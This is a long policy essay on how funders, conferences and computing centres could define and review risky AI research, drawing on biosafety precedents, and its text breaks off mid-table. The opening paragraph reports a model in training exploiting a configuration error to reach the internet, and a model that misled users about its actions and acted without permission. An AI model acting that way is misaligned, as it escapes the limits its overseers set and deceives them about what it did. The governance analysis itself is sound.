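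OpenAI has shown that it will stop work even when this sets back its own plans. In August it paused RL training on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor in tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes acted without permission.

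None of these decisions shows that an internal reviewer can sustain a refusal that goes against the company's interests. The two training pauses followed security failures that OpenAI had to fix anyway. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the GPT-6.1 decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI refused to sell that version but hoped to continue the research with more RL training on the same underlying model.

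An earlier dispute is less encouraging. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, based on messages seen by The New York Times, that executives put the release schedule first. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on problems. The two employees had no veto, so the case does not test the new system, but a reviewer with a veto would face the same pressure to keep to the release schedule.

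The company's structure may add to that pressure. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, OpenAI reorganised in 2026 and put its safety teams under a vice-president for research and safety who reports to the chief research officer. If that arrangement still applies, a head of safety who vetoes a run is refusing something her own superiors may want. Goryachev (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI also dissolved the team that tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks and divided the work among other groups.

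OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they believe they were fired for speaking up for safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage employees from writing strong dissents.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the results "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, so a project could apparently pass without either body examining it.

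Companies can also change the rules that their reviewers apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reviewer could then no longer cite the old promise to refuse a training run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI also raised concerns about competition. In a December proposal for shared limits on AI capabilities, which left the exact threshold open, OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone could lose ground to its rivals.

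An internal reviewer can probably delay a run to fix a specific fault, especially after an embarrassing incident, but would find it much harder to keep refusing a profitable line of research while competitors pursued it. Developers could strengthen the reviewer's position. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which received the power to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The board could explicitly extend this power to training runs and let only the committee dismiss the head of safety. OpenAI could also require executives who overrule a refusal to give the committee written reasons. Four outside organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models, under publishing limits described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They could then check how often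 executives overruled refusals.

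## Defining which AI research needs approval

Before a funder, conference or computing centre can require approval, it has to tell researchers which projects need it. Dangerous work goes ahead without review if the definition is too narrow, but a definition that is too broad makes reviewers spend their time on harmless proposals and gives researchers more reason to avoid review. Drafters can list items, such as named pathogens, list outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, or leave reviewers to judge each project. Most rules in biology have mixed these approaches.

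### Lists and outcomes in pathogen rules

The older US rules on dual-use research combined listed agents with listed experiments. The last version was the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which was due to take effect in May 2025. The July 2026 pathogen policy has since replaced it, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules. The 2024 policy had two categories, and research fell into the less dangerous one if it met three tests:

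1. It used a listed agent. The list included the pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated most strictly, along with nearly all those in NIH's two highest risk groups.
2. Experts would reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts or resistance to treatment.
3. The institution or the funding agency judged that someone could use the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

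Checking the list first saves work, because a researcher can tell in a minute whether an organism is on it, and most biologists would never need to think about the other two tests. The list also kept some useful research out of this category. It explicitly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium, so it would not have covered the kind of drug-resistance study that NIH suspended in 2025 under a definition based on outcomes.

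But work that gives dangerous properties to an unlisted organism fails the first test, so it falls outside this category no matter how harmful the result is. The US government acknowledged this in the 2024 policy, but for most such research it only encouraged scientists to stay vigilant. It dropped the fixed list for the more dangerous category, which covered any pathogen that was likely to spread widely in people and cause serious disease, or that scientists might modify to do so.

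Lists also fall behind the science. In 1977, NIH's rules on gene splicing allowed scientists to use only certified vectors, the pieces of DNA that carry a gene into bacteria. Cook-Deegan describes how Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a vector that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a different vector, which was certified the following month but was technically inferior and less safe.

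The July 2026 policy relies on seven outcomes rather than a list of agents. When officials were considering changes to the earlier rules, MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, warned that moving away from defined lists would lead to "dramatically different interpretations of risk and uneven enforcement". At some institutions, one person oversees all the research and can't be an expert in every field. MITRE suggested training, answers to common questions and a staffed office that institutions could contact for help.

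RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper published six weeks after the new policy, addresses the same difficulty. It recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. Both human experts and AI systems could use the criteria to review proposals.

Defined criteria would make two universities more likely to reach the same decision about the same experiment. A rejected applicant could also see which criterion the project met and dispute that finding. But somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much, and a researcher who knows the threshold can design a project to stay just below it. AI reviewers would make such a system cheaper to run, but they would have the same difficulty as human reviewers with a proposal that leaves out important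 facts.

The name of a field is a much worse guide than either kind of list. Signature Science's *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function* started with nearly 20,100 biomedical papers that used the phrase "gain of function" in their titles or abstracts. Several rounds of sorting by people and machines left 145 that appeared dangerous. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post about the same review, counts only 15 that meet the federal criteria. The two counts may reflect different standards, but both are below 1% of the papers. The post also points out that most dangerous research does not use the label. A rule covering "AI agents" or "autonomous systems" would probably work just as badly.

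### The mitochondrial-transfer case

The 1995 proposal to prevent mitochondrial disease shows that a rule written with one technique in mind can miss another with a similar effect. In the 1980s, debate about inherited genetic changes focused mainly on adding or altering genes in eggs, sperm or embryos. Rubenstein and his colleagues instead proposed moving an egg's nucleus into a donor's egg, which would change what a child inherited without gene splicing.

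The RAC's rules covered only gene splicing, so they did not apply to this germline change. According to Cook-Deegan, a private advisory board had reliable information by 1997 that a pregnancy intended to avoid the disease was already under way outside federally funded research.

German law covered the same procedure because it made germline intervention a crime. Cook-Deegan thought this was a mistake because the law would stop a couple from having a healthy child genetically related to both of them, and he could not identify anyone it would protect from a particular harm. Someone who objects to all inherited changes would say the law worked properly. Drafters therefore need to decide what a rule should prevent before they can tell whether its wording covers too much or too little.

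Cook-Deegan's alternative was to review a broad range of projects and judge the risks and benefits of each. Reviewers could then have considered mitochondrial transfer without first deciding whether it counted as germline therapy. This approach works well for unusual proposals, but researchers cannot easily predict the decision, and someone must still define which projects need review. In AI, a definition broad enough to cover every unexpected danger might cover most of machine learning.

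### Adapting the dual-use categories to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis took seven categories that a US biosecurity advisory board drew up in 2007 and rewrote each for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

| Research on a biological agent that | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes it more harmful | Strengthens disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks |
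| Disrupts immunity or vaccination | Outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| Makes it resist treatment or evade detection | Produces unpredictable or undetectable behaviour without reliable controls |
| Makes it more stable or easier to spread | Disguises malicious code, or generates harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Changes which hosts it can infect | Makes attacks cheaper, so that more people can carry them out |
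| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Leads to new kinds of harm, or automates known ones such as phishing |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude from these criteria that research on language models and generative AI as a whole can count as dual-use research of concern. They say this label does not imply prohibition. They want it to make researchers and politicians more aware of the risks, and to encourage safety measures such as standard tests for misuse and independent attempts to make models behave badly.

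The categories may serve that purpose, but they would not work as a trigger for review. Almost any improvement that makes a language model cheaper to run fits the fifth row, and a popular writing assistant fits the sixth. A review body needs a definition that separates projects that need approval from those that don't, and these categories cover both.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also discuss why dual-use rules had little lasting effect on biologists. The advisory board had asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across 14 categories of possible damage. They write that this language suited regulators and lawyers better than working scientists. They expect AI to be even harder to assess, because developers often build a general model without a specific purpose to measure its benefits against.

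### Controlled and prohibited research in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is far better than humans at every mental task. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, fear that such a system could cause human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit research by law, which is stronger than requiring review, but a review body could use the same categories of research. They suggest that countries could start by restricting publication and funding.

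Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs;
- methods for training a model on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's limits on training;
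- advances in manufacturing chips for AI;
- more powerful or more efficient designs for those chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general cognitive abilities. A Research Controls division would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under government monitoring, and the division could review their work. Each government would have to prevent prohibited research at home and could not support it elsewhere by funding, teaching or publishing it.

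The division would include a representative from every member country. It would answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lay and could propose moving them as the science changed. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's governing council, could each veto a change. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This process handles outdated lists better than a statute would, though either country could use its veto to keep a new method legal.

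Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the size of training runs is not enough. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². If the trend continued, the time before a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations needed only 10²² would be

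ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If approval depends on how much computing power a model's training uses, more efficient methods could eventually let someone train a model as capable as those that need approval without asking for it. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might also need little computing power from the start.

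They accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", since governments could abuse the power to track researchers and the restrictions would delay useful technology. But they argue that private development of superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and that narrow rules and international oversight could limit abuse. This argument is less persuasive to readers who think catastrophe is unlikely, because they will see the drawbacks as large and certain and the benefit as speculative.

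It is also unclear how anyone would apply the central test, because nobody has an agreed measure of how far a research project advances AI towards superintelligence, and a technique invented for drug discovery may work equally well in a general model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of plans to define and prohibit dangerous algorithmic research as "medium", meaning that the plans still needed significant work. It gave the same rating to defining limits on AI capabilities, but rated limits on computing power "high". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) studied how inspectors might check compliance, and left open which research to restrict.

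The draft has a more basic gap for a body concerned with specific dangerous abilities. Article VIII could treat a specialised model that designs toxins as a permitted application, because such a model might not advance general mental abilities.

### Why AI research is harder to sort

A biologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible must choose a virus, and a reviewer can ask about its properties. AI researchers often work on methods that aren't tied to a particular subject. A better way to train models on long, difficult problems could make them better at mathematics, programming and chemistry at once. Programming skill helps with both repairing and attacking software, so reviewers will often find that a project could help hackers. They would learn more by asking how much it would help, but that is harder to judge from a proposal.

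Small experiments can also be misleading. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work well in small tests do poorly at a larger scale. Research he cites found that the effect of several of the most important algorithmic advances depended on the size of the training run. A review body that asked for a pilot study, as a medical committee might, could therefore learn little about what the full project would produce.

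The amount of computing power used can't fully determine which research needs approval either. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a common AI processor, or about 10²¹ operations. That number of operations is a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval for a training run. A rule based on computing power would cover a company that uses a new method in a large model, but often not the researchers who invent it.

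Safety research also makes it harder to define which research needs approval. A team that trains a model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception may end up with the same model as a team with a hostile purpose.

### Whether to exempt safety research

An exemption would let researchers test models and defences without waiting. Delay is risky because the public may already be using a system whose weaknesses nobody has examined. A restriction meant to last until AI becomes safer would also defeat its purpose if it slowed the research needed to lift it. Scher and colleagues would consider ending their halt after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), among other conditions. But Article VIII does not expressly exempt alignment research. If a new training method made models both more honest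 and more capable, the classifying office would have to decide whether scientists could work on it.

The case against an exemption is that almost anyone can claim a protective purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a 2005 paper by scientists who had reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They wrote that historical curiosity had motivated them, and added in a late revision that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Both statements may have been true, but if stating a protective purpose had been enough to avoid review, every sensible applicant would have stated one.

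Some safety research is also among the most dangerous work a review body might examine. Scher and colleagues note that Anthropic's alignment team wants to automate alignment research, as a team at OpenAI did before the company disbanded it. A system that could do this could probably also do other AI research, including making more capable systems. Supporters hope such a system would solve safety problems faster than people can. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might be unsafe. Whoever is right, a general exemption for safety research would let this work go ahead without review.

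The United States Government policy of July 2026 handles a similar conflict by weighing benefits instead of granting an exemption. The government says it does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, but a project to develop one can still need review. If a team has to make a vaccine-resistant strain to improve a vaccine, reviewers may consider the benefit as well as the danger.

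A review body for AI could do the same, but exempt work that only tests an existing model without making it more capable. This would free many evaluations from review without requiring anyone to judge the researchers' motives. Safety teams that train a dangerous model would still have to apply for approval, and could improve their chances by promising to keep the model on a secure system, publish no recipe for recreating it and delete it afterwards. These promises would reduce the risk, but someone could still steal the model before the team deletes it.

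### Testing a definition on six projects

The easiest way to find faults in a definition is to apply it to projects whose proper treatment seems fairly clear. Suppose a computing centre starts with this one:

A project needs approval if it will train or modify an AI model and its team intends, or should expect, the work to make the model better at helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, or improving AI systems without supervision. A team should expect a result if specialists in the field would see more than a trivial chance of it.

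The six projects in the table are invented, and the last column gives the answer that the centre would want.

| Project | Does the draft require approval? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability evaluation.** Researchers put a fixed set of virology questions to an existing model and report its score. | No | No |
| **Biology model.** A laboratory trains a model on measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus's ability to spread. | Yes | Yes |
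| **Automated AI research.** A company trains a system to design and run experiments that improve its successor, with nobody checking each step. | Yes | Yes |
| **Efficiency gain.** A university group develops a way to train any language model with a third of the usual computing power. | No | Depends on the aim |
| **Alarm test.** A safety team trains a small, outdated model to attempt break-ins on a sealed network, to see whether its alarm system notices. | Yes | No |
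| **Attack tool.** A security firm downloads a model and, without changing it, connects it to software that lets it find and break into networks on its own. | No | Yes |

The draft wrongly includes the alarm test because the word "better" compares the small model with its own earlier version. The small model becomes better at hacking, but it remains much worse than models anyone can download. The centre should care about what the project adds to existing dangers. The same fault can bring routine tuberculosis research under a rule about drug resistance.

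The attack tool is a wrong omission. Its dangerous ability comes from the software around the model, and the draft covers only training and modification. This repeats the RAC's mistake of tying a rule to one technique. A second draft could correct both faults:

> A project needs approval if its team will train, modify or equip an AI system and intends or should expect the system to become better than any freely available one at helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or improving AI systems without supervision. A team should expect this result if specialists in the field would see more than a trivial chance of it.

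The alarm test no longer needs approval, but the attack tool does unless something equally capable is already free to download. The biology model and the automated researcher still need approval if specialists think they might surpass the free alternatives. The capability evaluation remains exempt because it doesn't give anyone new capabilities.

If the centre compares projects with free systems, one developer's public release of a very dangerous model would exempt every project up to that level from review. The centre could instead compare projects with a dated list of reference systems, and add a new model only after deciding that it should count. Researchers would have to check the list, and the centre would have to keep it current. The list would set only the point of comparison, so a dangerous project that used an unlisted model would still need review.

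The efficiency gain still falls outside the definition. It equals about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and it would help train a dangerous model as much as a translation system. The centre could add a rule covering any method that cuts the computing needed by at least a factor of three. But the saving might disappear in a larger training run, and the rule would lead the centre to review general machine-learning research. The centre could reasonably leave such methods out if it wants to block only biological, cyber and self-improvement projects, but it has to include them if it wants to slow progress towards superintelligence.

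## Setting up and running the review

Once a definition has established which projects need approval, the review procedure determines how many of them go ahead and how long they wait. A review body can be strict or lenient at every step, from the application form to the final progress report. A rule that looks minor, such as what happens when a deadline passes, can affect the outcome more than the reviewers' opinions do.

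### Attestation

Most reviews start with applicants describing their own project. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), applicants have little incentive to mention possible harm because funders' criteria mostly concern benefits to society. Even honest applicants miss things. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, a study of proposals to an EU research programme, cites evidence that researchers are generally poor at spotting ethical problems in their own work.

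Some of Stanford's AI grants have to wait for a panel called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, compared what applicants wrote about the risks of 35 small projects with what the reviewers wrote in reply. On 26 of the projects, reviewers raised a problem that the applicants had not mentioned. Early applicants also tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking applicants to explain what they would do about it.

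Specific questions help researchers spot risks in their own work. Several Stanford researchers complained that the form was vague, and one said it was very difficult to poke holes in your own story. The organisers later added examples. Stanford HAI (2024), the university institute whose grants the panel reviews, describes a team that planned to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples to fill in the form, the team realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. Training may help too. Institutions covered by the July 2026 pathogen policy will have to train their researchers every year, according to Mondaq.

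The funder must also decide how to treat a blank answer. Counting it as "no" lets careless applicants through, while returning the form makes them wait.

### Screening

Someone then has to pick out the proposals that need a full review. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written for funders of life science research, divides the work into three steps:

1. **Rapid screening.** The funder checks whether a project involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, a change that could make an agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose danger is unknown. If it involves none of these, the project needs only the usual checks.
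2. **Detailed assessment.** The funder estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, compares it with the benefits and looks for a safer way to reach the same goal.
3. **Risk mitigation.** The funder checks the laboratory's safety staff, its security and its plan for handling sensitive results, and may pay for improvements or decline the proposal.

The first step "takes minutes, not weeks", according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Funders apply it only to proposals they have already shortlisted on scientific merit, and Stanford uses the same order. This saves reviewers' time, but the funder already wants the project by the time anyone asks whether it is dangerous.

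An AI funder couldn't simply copy the questions, because NTI is still developing its guidance for purely computational work and the current version does not cover AI-enabled biological design. But the category of unknown danger is worth copying. On many forms, an applicant who can't name a risk passes, whereas NTI's rule sends a project with an unfamiliar agent to detailed assessment. In AI, the same rule would require detailed assessment of more projects that use new training methods with effects nobody can predict.

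To estimate how much work screening creates, suppose a body receives 1,000 proposals a year and 20 of them belong to the restricted category. Suppose also that screening catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The numbers in this and the section's other calculations are illustrative.

| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for full review | 18 | 49 | 67 |
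| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| All proposals | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the full reviews are unnecessary, even though the screeners judge 95% of the harmless projects correctly. If each full review takes 40 expert hours, the total is 2,680 hours, or two working weeks a year from each of about 34 experts.

More cautious screeners might catch 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The body would then do 117 full reviews, which would take 4,680 hours, so catching one more of the 20 would take 2,000 extra hours. That could be worthwhile if the project might kill many people, but the body would need more reviewers.

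A vague screening question would create far more work. Stanford HAI reports that possible deliberate misuse came up in 61% of its projects. If screeners flagged every such project, a body with 1,000 proposals would need 610 full reviews, which would take 24,400 hours. Screeners have to ask how much harm misuse could do, not just whether it is possible.

Random audits would find few of the missed projects. Auditing 25% of the 933 unflagged proposals, the highest rate the 2026 pathogen policy allows, means checking about 233. Those would include 0.5 missed projects on average, with a 44% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. A body could do better by concentrating its audits on projects that use sensitive data or on applicants who have given wrong answers before.

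Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students screen proposals could cut the number that professors read by about half.

### Choosing the reviewers

The RAC earned enough respect to review the work of world-famous scientists. Cook-Deegan reports the reasons given by LeRoy Walters, who had chaired its gene therapy working group. The committee met in public, and reporters covered it regularly and accurately. Its members were nationally recognised experts in fields including biology, medicine, law, ethics, public policy and consumer advocacy. They knew the science but were not direct competitors of the applicants, and they called in other specialists when necessary. Membership rotated, and the committee often revised its published list of questions for researchers.

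Walters was describing a process he had helped to run, and nobody has tested which features mattered most. But the Cline case supports using a national committee. UCLA's local committee had serious difficulty judging an experiment of worldwide importance by the head of one of the university's own divisions. Cook-Deegan points out that gene therapists were local stars who attracted money and publicity, and that a national body could bring in the best experts with less concern about the local effects. A panel inside an AI company would have the same difficulty judging the work of the company's leading researchers.

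Open meetings are harder to arrange for dangerous AI capability research, because discussing in detail how to improve a hacking model could help attackers. The review body could discuss technical details in private and still publish its criteria, its votes and a general account of its reasons.

A review can be strict even if it excludes competitors. Cline at first resisted an outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from rivals. UCLA let him reject direct competitors as reviewers, and all four consultants it then used judged his experiment premature. In AI, it may be hard to find specialists who have no shares in a leading company and no hope of working for one. A review body could ask people with such ties for technical advice without letting them vote.

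Political selection of members, as on the fetal tissue board of 2020, is harder to prevent because somebody has to appoint them. Staggered terms would slow it. If a 15-member body replaced five members each year, a new minister would need two rounds of appointments to choose a majority. Members should also stay until their successors arrive, or a minister could stop the body from working by making no appointments.

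Cook-Deegan also advised against asking one body to both review projects and lead the national debate about them. The RAC and the EAB tried to do both, and neither had as much influence on policy as the commissions that only wrote reports. He thought combining the two jobs might also have doomed the EAB planned in 1988. A body that reviews AI projects would do better to let others decide whether the country should build self-improving AI at all.

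### Full review at Stanford

The ESR is a rare working example of making AI research conditional on review. In its first year, at least two professors read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one with a different perspective. They scored their concern from 1 to 5, without showing applicants the score, and met to discuss the most difficult cases. The first comments were anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. Applicants either passed or had to reply, sometimes more than once. The funding programme released no money until the process ended, but the programme, not the ESR, made the final decision.

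Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the process, report that it covered 41 proposals that year. The panel sent back all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. But in interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One was reconsidering the project's main research question, while another had already collected the data that the reviewers were worried about. The survey did not measure what researchers thought beforehand, and some had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so the results may overstate the review's benefits.

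By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of AI research, according to Stanford HAI. When no reasonable safeguard is enough, the panel explains its objection to the researchers and informs the funder. Stanford HAI does not report how often this has happened.

The panel can be lenient about misuse. One team planned to analyse satellite images and similar data for environmental purposes. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its methods for surveillance, but argued that they could already collect better data. Reviewers objected that naming the danger would not prevent it, but they let the project pass without requiring a reply.

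The panel pressed harder on the tool for predicting toxicity, asking for more than the researchers' promise to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. The panel then began writing its own framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. If a review body wrote such standards before it opened, projects would not have to wait while it worked them out.

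Most researchers in the survey thought the panel should have the power to reject proposals. Eleven of those interviewed agreed, but five of them wanted it to try hard to improve a project first. Engineers were more doubtful, and one feared that reviewers would stop people from studying important problems. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have if it faced no consequences for approving a harmful project. The panel refused no projects, partly because it had decided to act as a coach. At least one member had wanted to veto several.

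### Reaching a decision

The strictness of a review depends partly on its voting rule. Suppose five reviewers judge a project independently, and each has an 80% chance of approving it. A majority will approve it 94% of the time, but all five will approve it only 33% of the time. Requiring unanimous approval could therefore block most projects even if the typical reviewer is fairly sympathetic.

The rules must also settle who bears the burden of proof. NTI puts it on the applicant and the funder. Research that could cause widespread harm should proceed only if they can show that:

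- the team will work safely, securely and responsibly;
- the team has minimised the remaining risk;
- the project should bring substantial public health benefits soon, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world;
- no safer research could achieve the same ends.

Much basic research would fail the third test because its benefits are distant or uncertain. A funder that applied the test strictly could come close to a de facto ban without judging any project too dangerous.

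Conditional approval is less restrictive than rejection. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). In 2023 the organisers of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Conditions let useful projects proceed, but somebody has to check that the authors meet them.

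Researchers need to know when they have permission to start. During the 1977 rat insulin experiments at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the RAC approved a vector only provisionally because it wanted more data, but Axel Ullrich took "approved" to mean "certified" for use. He had heard the news secondhand, from someone at the laboratory after a scientist phoned it in from Miami, and he had been in the United States for only six months. Another researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

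The mistake took weeks to correct. Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the vector, but he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. The parties to a patent case 20 years later still disputed what happened once the scientists knew. Conditions at NIH had made confusion likely. Its office for gene-splicing research described itself as "desperately understaffed", and even formal decisions often reached universities by phone. The RAC met four times a year, while laboratories were working day and night to be the first to clone the gene.

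A review body can avoid confusion about whether a project has permission by always using the same word for permission and issuing a dated document that names the project and the conditions of approval. Whoever controls the project's money or computers should check that document before releasing them.

It should also be clear who gives permission. UCLA had two committees that could have reviewed Cline's proposal, one for human subjects and one for biosafety, and each at first deferred to the other. To avoid the biosafety committee, Cline and his colleagues planned to break up the DNA so that it no longer counted as gene-spliced. Cook-Deegan says this was arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patient. NIH's draft biosafety policy, published in August 2026, would reduce such overlap by letting work overseen by another federal agency proceed once that agency has cleared it. This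 is simple, but it could leave gaps if the other agency asks different questions.

### When the body has not decided

A default rule determines whether a project can proceed before the review body decides. If the project must wait for approval, anything that delays the decision blocks the research, such as a backlog, a meeting with too few members or a committee that nobody has appointed. The missing EAB blocked IVF research for 13 years this way. If silence counts as consent, as it did for Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant, the same delays let research through.

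| If the deadline passes | Effect of a backlog | Effect of an empty committee |
|---|---|---|
| The project waits | Delays every project in the queue | Blocks the whole category |
| The project goes ahead | Lets some projects through without review | Lets the whole category through |
| A named official must decide | Moves the work to someone with less expertise | Leaves the official responsible for every project |
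| The applicant can appeal | Delays projects, but gives applicants a way out | Leaves the decisions to the appeal body |

Suppose the review body must carry out 67 full reviews a year but can complete only 50. If projects must wait for review, the queue grows by 17 a year, and after two years a new applicant waits about eight months. If projects can go ahead once the review deadline passes, about 17 a year will eventually go ahead without review. If these are typical of the flagged projects, four or five of them belong in the restricted category, more than twice as many as the screeners missed.

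If projects go ahead by default at the deadline, an applicant can gain by sending a long, confusing proposal that reviewers can't finish in time. Reviewers may respond by refusing anything they haven't understood, or by asking for more information to extend the deadline. The rules therefore need to specify which requests extend the deadline, and by how long.

Waiting is the better default when

*pH* > *D*,

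where *p* is the chance that the project is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do and *D* the cost of delay. In the screening example, *p* is about 27% for a flagged project and 0.2% for an unflagged one. The same possible harm would therefore justify a delay about 125 times as costly for the flagged project. A body could use both defaults, letting a project start if nobody flags it within two weeks but making flagged projects wait for a decision.

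A funder that wants to screen projects rather than ban them should also plan for the review body to stop functioning. The funder could send overdue cases to an official who must sign a decision, or suspend the review requirement if the body has had too few members for six months. Someone who wants a lasting de facto ban would leave out both provisions, so that projects stay blocked when the body can't review them.

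### Appeal

An appeal can mean a new decision or only a check that the reviewers followed their own rules. A new decision gives applicants a better chance but needs a second group of experts, like the committee of five in the cryptography plan. The project should normally stay on hold during an appeal, since otherwise the work could be finished before the appeal is decided.

If only applicants can appeal, appeals can only make the system more lenient. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of the flagged projects, refusing about five of the 49 harmless ones and approving about two of the 18 dangerous ones. The five refused applicants can appeal, but no applicant has a reason to challenge the two mistaken approvals. A review body could correct this by also allowing appeals from any reviewer who voted against a project, or from the funder's safety staff.

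Applicants should also be able to appeal when the body has not replied or has declined to consider the proposal. Otherwise, the body could avoid appeals by never formally refusing anything, as the RAC did with germline gene therapy.

### Monitoring approved projects

Reviewers usually approve a plan, which may later change. Committees that review research on human subjects require researchers to apply again if they alter the design, and each approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years. Bernstein and colleagues wanted Stanford's researchers to report changes in their annual grant reports.

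A year is a long time for an approval to last in AI research, where a team can retrain a model in an afternoon. An approval could instead cover a named model, a particular set of data and a maximum amount of computing, so that the team has to return to the reviewers before going beyond any of them. The strict default is that work stops if an approval expires before the reviewers decide on its renewal.

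Teams can also prepare for dangerous findings they did not expect. Before paying for a risky project, a funder that follows NTI's guidance asks for a plan to pause work and report such findings.

Checking documents is easy but can mislead. In the late 1970s, an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for gene-splicing experiments by Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who openly called the dangers "imaginary". NIH put his gene-splicing grants on hold for five months. Investigators then found that his laboratory had always followed the safety rules, and that Harvard, NIH and Thomas shared the blame for the missing paperwork. A reporter at *Science* made the violation at UCSF public. To find real violations, a review body needs to look at what laboratories are doing and give staff a safe way to report problems.

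Thomas had also misled Harvard's biosafety committee by claiming that NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory. Cook-Deegan calls this a transparent attempt to pressure the committee. Reviewers could avoid such pressure by checking such claims directly with the funder.

### Spotting a failing review

A review body can publish figures that help outsiders notice when it is failing, though most have more than one explanation.

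| Possible failure | Sign | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
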